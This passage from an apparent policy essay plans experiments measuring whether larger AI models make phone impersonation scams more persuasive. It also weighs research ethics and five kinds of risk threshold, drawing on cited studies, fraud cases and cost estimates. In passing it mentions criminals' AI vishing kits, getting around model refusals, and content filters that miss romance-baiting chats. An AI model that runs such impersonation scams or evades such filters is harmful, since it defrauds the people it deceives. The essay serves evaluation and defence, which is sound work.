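| 1% | 1.2% | 42,700 |

A test should be planned to detect small differences. In the political experiments, a tenfold increase in scale added between 1.6 and 2.9 points, although those were points on an opinion scale and may not translate into compliance. The test should also use a request that a fair number of people will obey. The relative increase in the last row is the same as from 10% to 12%, but detecting it takes 11 times as many people.

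Fitting a line through all five sizes is cheaper than comparing them in pairs. If compliance rises by 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, from 10% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 100 billion, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × 0.12 × 0.88 / (0.02² × 2.5) = about 830 per model

or 4,100 in total. The 2.5 measures how far apart the sizes are on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that the line is straight, and a test this small would be poor at showing whether the benefit levels off.

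With the same 4,100 people, the test can also measure the average effect of each cue, because every call has either a familiar or an unfamiliar number, and the other cues vary in the same way. Testing whether model size matters more when the caller lacks a familiar voice requires about 16,600 people, because detecting a difference between two slopes takes four times as many people as detecting a single slope equal to that difference.

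Skilled humans are expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their fundraisers £140 an hour. If calls last ten minutes, 3,800 of them would cost

3,800 × 10/60 × £140 = about £89,000

before any preparation or bonuses. The callers also differ in skill, so ten people making 380 calls each would give a less reliable average than a hundred people making 38.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

A test this large would deceive thousands of people. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no non-deceptive method would work. It forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. US federal rules allow a review board to waive consent only if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver.

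Tu and colleagues didn't ask for consent because asking would have revealed the test, but the Irvine experiment shows that consent doesn't ruin a test of this kind. Its students knew that a scam call would come, and 31% of those who answered still obeyed. The extra suspicion matters less for comparing model sizes than for estimating real success rates, because every model faces equally suspicious people.

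Researchers should therefore ask for consent to a test call at an unspecified time, without revealing the pretext or that the caller may be an AI. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' week of chats similarly agreed to let the researchers withhold some facts until the end, and they could leave at any time without penalty.

Gressel and colleagues also watched for distress. Software searched the messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and an assistant read them twice a day. A moderate warning would have paused both chats and led to a phone call the same day, while a severe one would have ended the person's participation and brought in the university's counsellors. Neither warning occurred, but one participant said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." A keyword search can't detect that kind of disappointment in advance, which is a reason to use short calls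 rather than long friendships to test the effect of model size.

The rule against severe distress excludes fake kidnappings and car accidents, even though the participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* thought a family emergency would work best. A cloned colleague asking about a failed payment is much milder, but testing that scenario can't show how people respond to a terrified daughter. The colleague has to consent to the cloning, and the researchers should delete the clone afterwards.

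Researchers should debrief each participant at the end of the call by revealing the truth and returning the money. Under the ethics code, this is preferable to waiting until the whole study is over, and researchers must let people withdraw their data. Early debriefing can let news of the study spread, as it did within hours in Arizona, but recruiting people from many workplaces would limit this.

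Adding model sizes raises an ethical problem because each one means deceiving hundreds or thousands more people. But a study that is too small deceives people without answering the question. Researchers can deceive fewer people by setting rules in advance for stopping early if the answer becomes clear. They can also choose pretexts without deceiving anyone. Francia and colleagues told their participants that the emails were simulated, which let each person compare several messages and explain their reasoning.

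Gressel and colleagues offered the code for their agent only to verified researchers. The same caution would apply to any model trained not to refuse impersonation.

### Capability, risk and the place of model size

A developer who measured an effect of model size would still have to decide what to do about it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds on training compute, capabilities and risk (the likelihood and severity of harm). Other industries already use limits on risk. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

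Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled because they limit harm directly, but estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and basing decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. Compute would serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. For impersonation, even this filter may miss too many models, since post-training can matter more than scale.

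### Success rates: a fixed limit or parity with people

The simplest capability threshold is a fixed compliance rate. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards if more than 10% of people in a standard test give the impostor their code. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable.

But compliance depends heavily on the request, as it did in Irvine, so a developer could easily meet a fixed rate by choosing a request that people are unlikely to grant. The choice of task may also change which model looks most dangerous. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in six kinds of task. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. The study measured how often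 models manipulate, not how well, but it is still a good reason not to rely on one pretext.

A fixed rate therefore requires a standard set of pretexts, requests and participants, as well as a rule about uncertainty. If 36 of 400 people comply (9%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 12%, so the true rate could well be above a 10% limit. Requiring the top of the interval to be below the limit would give developers a reason to run larger tests.

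A threshold of parity with skilled human impostors avoids some of these problems, because the people and the models make the same requests of the same kind of target. If targets become warier, both success rates should fall. The threshold is also easy to interpret, because at parity an offender could replace a skilled caller with software that is just as persuasive.

A threshold based on matching skilled humans misleads when the software is worse than they are but much cheaper. Whether AI passes the threshold also depends on how the two sides communicate. Judged by the contest with debaters, AI has already passed skilled humans in written political argument, but only when it can write faster than they do. A developer would therefore find parity if it tested slow replies and a clear AI lead if it tested fast ones.

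Small studies bias this threshold too, because someone could report a statistically insignificant gap as parity. The threshold should specify how close counts as equal, such as within 2 percentage points, and the test needs enough people to show that the gap is that small. It also needs skilled human callers each time it is run, since last year's human result may not apply to this year's targets.

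### Uplift and the cost of a success

A threshold on uplift would limit how much a new model adds to what offenders can already do with freely available tools. This is closest to what a developer controls, because withholding a model can't undo the harm from models that anyone can download. When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the absolute increase in risk. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, doubling the success rate of a rare scam may matter less than raising that of a common one by a tenth.

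The threshold fails if the baseline rises with every release. Suppose free tools get 10% compliance, the limit is 2 points of uplift, and each new model adds 1.5 points before becoming free itself. Five successive releases would pass, and compliance would reach 17.5%. If the baseline stayed at the original 10%, the second release would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues also worry about including competitors' expected releases in the baseline, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless.

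Measuring uplift requires adding a test group in which the best free model plays the impostor with equally good instructions. The groups also need to be large, because confirming that uplift is below 2 points requires about as many people as detecting an uplift of 2 points.

A threshold on cost per successful deception would cover the danger that Heiding and colleagues consider most important at present, which is cheap automation. The calculation is

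cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

In an invented example, a human call costs $6 and works 6% of the time, so each success costs $100. An AI call costs 40 cents and works 2% of the time, so each success costs $20. The AI would pass a parity threshold because it is a third as convincing, but it would fail one based on cost per success because each success costs a fifth as much.

Cost per success can badly understate the danger of frauds that are expensive to carry out. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) describes a case from January 2024 in which a finance worker in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with deepfakes of colleagues and authorised transfers of about $25 million. If the preparation cost $100,000 (another invented figure), that one success cost 5,000 times as much as the AI call above, so this threshold would rate it far less dangerous. Dividing the cost by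 the money stolen corrects the mistake. The Hong Kong fraud would have cost 0.4 cents per dollar stolen, compared with 4 cents for a $20 success that brings in $500.

The data would include the prices of models, speech synthesis and phone calls, and the cost of finding targets and getting around refusals. These prices change quickly. A model could cross the threshold a year after release just because speech synthesis had become cheaper, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation regularly.

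### Expected yearly losses

A limit on expected yearly losses is the only one of the five that directly concerns harm to victims. It accounts for both how convincing impostors are and how many calls they make. Regulators could also express losses from fraud and cyberattacks in the same units, which would help them avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk.

The estimate itself is the weak point:

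extra losses = attempts × success rate × average loss − losses without the model

If each of the first three numbers could be twice or half its best estimate, their product could be eight times too high or too low. With a best estimate of $100 million, the true figure could then be anywhere from $12.5 million to $800 million. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the low end of each range. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step, so that nobody can easily steer the final answer. This would suit the steps from first contact to loss.

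Official loss totals are too coarse to check the estimate afterwards. Reported American losses to impostors rose by almost $600 million in 2025, so nobody could detect an extra $100 million from one model in the total.

Better case records would help. Ashraf proposes a standard form for each fraud, including the channels the offender used, how long the victim had to decide, whether the victim tried to check, how strong the evidence of AI was, and how much money was lost. So far, the form has been filled in only for the Hong Kong case. To show which cues make a difference, it would also have to cover failed attempts.

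A loss limit can still help set the other thresholds. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep et al., 2026) puts reported American losses from automated calls at $1.1 billion in 2025. Suppose a regulator decides that one new model may add at most $110 million, or 10%. If losses rise in proportion to compliance and offenders make no more calls than before, this limit corresponds to a rise in compliance from 10% to 11% in the test. Detecting that rise would take about 14,700 people per model, which is about as many as anyone is likely to pay for.

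If offenders also made 10% more calls because the model was cheaper, losses would rise by

1.10 × 1.10 − 1 = 21%

and exceed the limit. A compliance test would show only half of the problem. Uplift and cost therefore work best together, with a loss limit to decide how much of each is too much. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists fraud by social engineering among the dangers of AI-assisted cyber operations, likewise wants developers to accompany capability thresholds with an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

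Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the tolerance. Since some fraud is inevitable, two limits may work better than one, as in the nuclear industry. Above the upper limit, the developer couldn't release the model. Between the two, it would have to keep reducing the risk until further measures cost grossly more than they were worth.

### What if free models are already good enough?

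The strongest objection to all five thresholds is that an offender who can't use the newest model will use an older one. Anyone can download a small language model and a voice system and run them without a developer's supervision. If free models can already carry out a convincing scam call, extra safeguards on the most advanced model may mainly inconvenience honest users.

Some evidence suggests that criminals don't need the newest models. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Group-IB found criminals already offering a kit in which an AI poses as a bank employee on the phone. The kit uses a small language model from 2024. KnowBe4 sells training against such attacks, and its article gives no success rate, so this shows that criminals want automated calls but not that the calls work well.

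The same example also weakens the objection, because the kit relies on commercial services. Their owners can look for suspicious accounts and close them, which they couldn't do if the criminals ran everything on their own computers. Criminals may prefer commercial services because they are easier to use or better, and a test of uplift could measure how much they would lose by switching to tools they run themselves.

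Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated tax scams and 250 simulated romance-baiting chats. The best filter flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, but none of the filters correctly detected any of the romance-baiting chats, because friendly messages contain nothing to flag. A threshold that triggered only filters like these would do little about slow scams such as romance baiting, regardless of who owned the model.

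The objection is probably right for short, scripted calls, which don't require a very capable model. It is less convincing for long conversations, where nobody has measured how far free models lag behind.

Even where the objection succeeds, it applies to thresholds as a way of restricting models. Tracking uplift would still help banks, employers and phone companies to choose their defences, particularly if the test varied the cues separately:

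- If cloned voices account for most of the uplift, employers should require staff to call back on a number they already have before paying anyone.
- If the uplift comes from keeping people talking and answering their doubts, banks should delay unusual payments, so that the customer has time to think after the call ends.
- If a familiar number makes the impostor much more effective, phone companies should give priority to caller authentication, which checks that the displayed number really belongs to the caller.

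Ashraf predicts that as more organisations adopt callbacks, offenders will find ways to answer the verification call themselves, using a cloned voice. None of the experiments in the table measured whether a callback or a payment delay stops an impostor. Researchers could add these defences to the test, assigning them at random like the cues, and measure which still work against the best free model.
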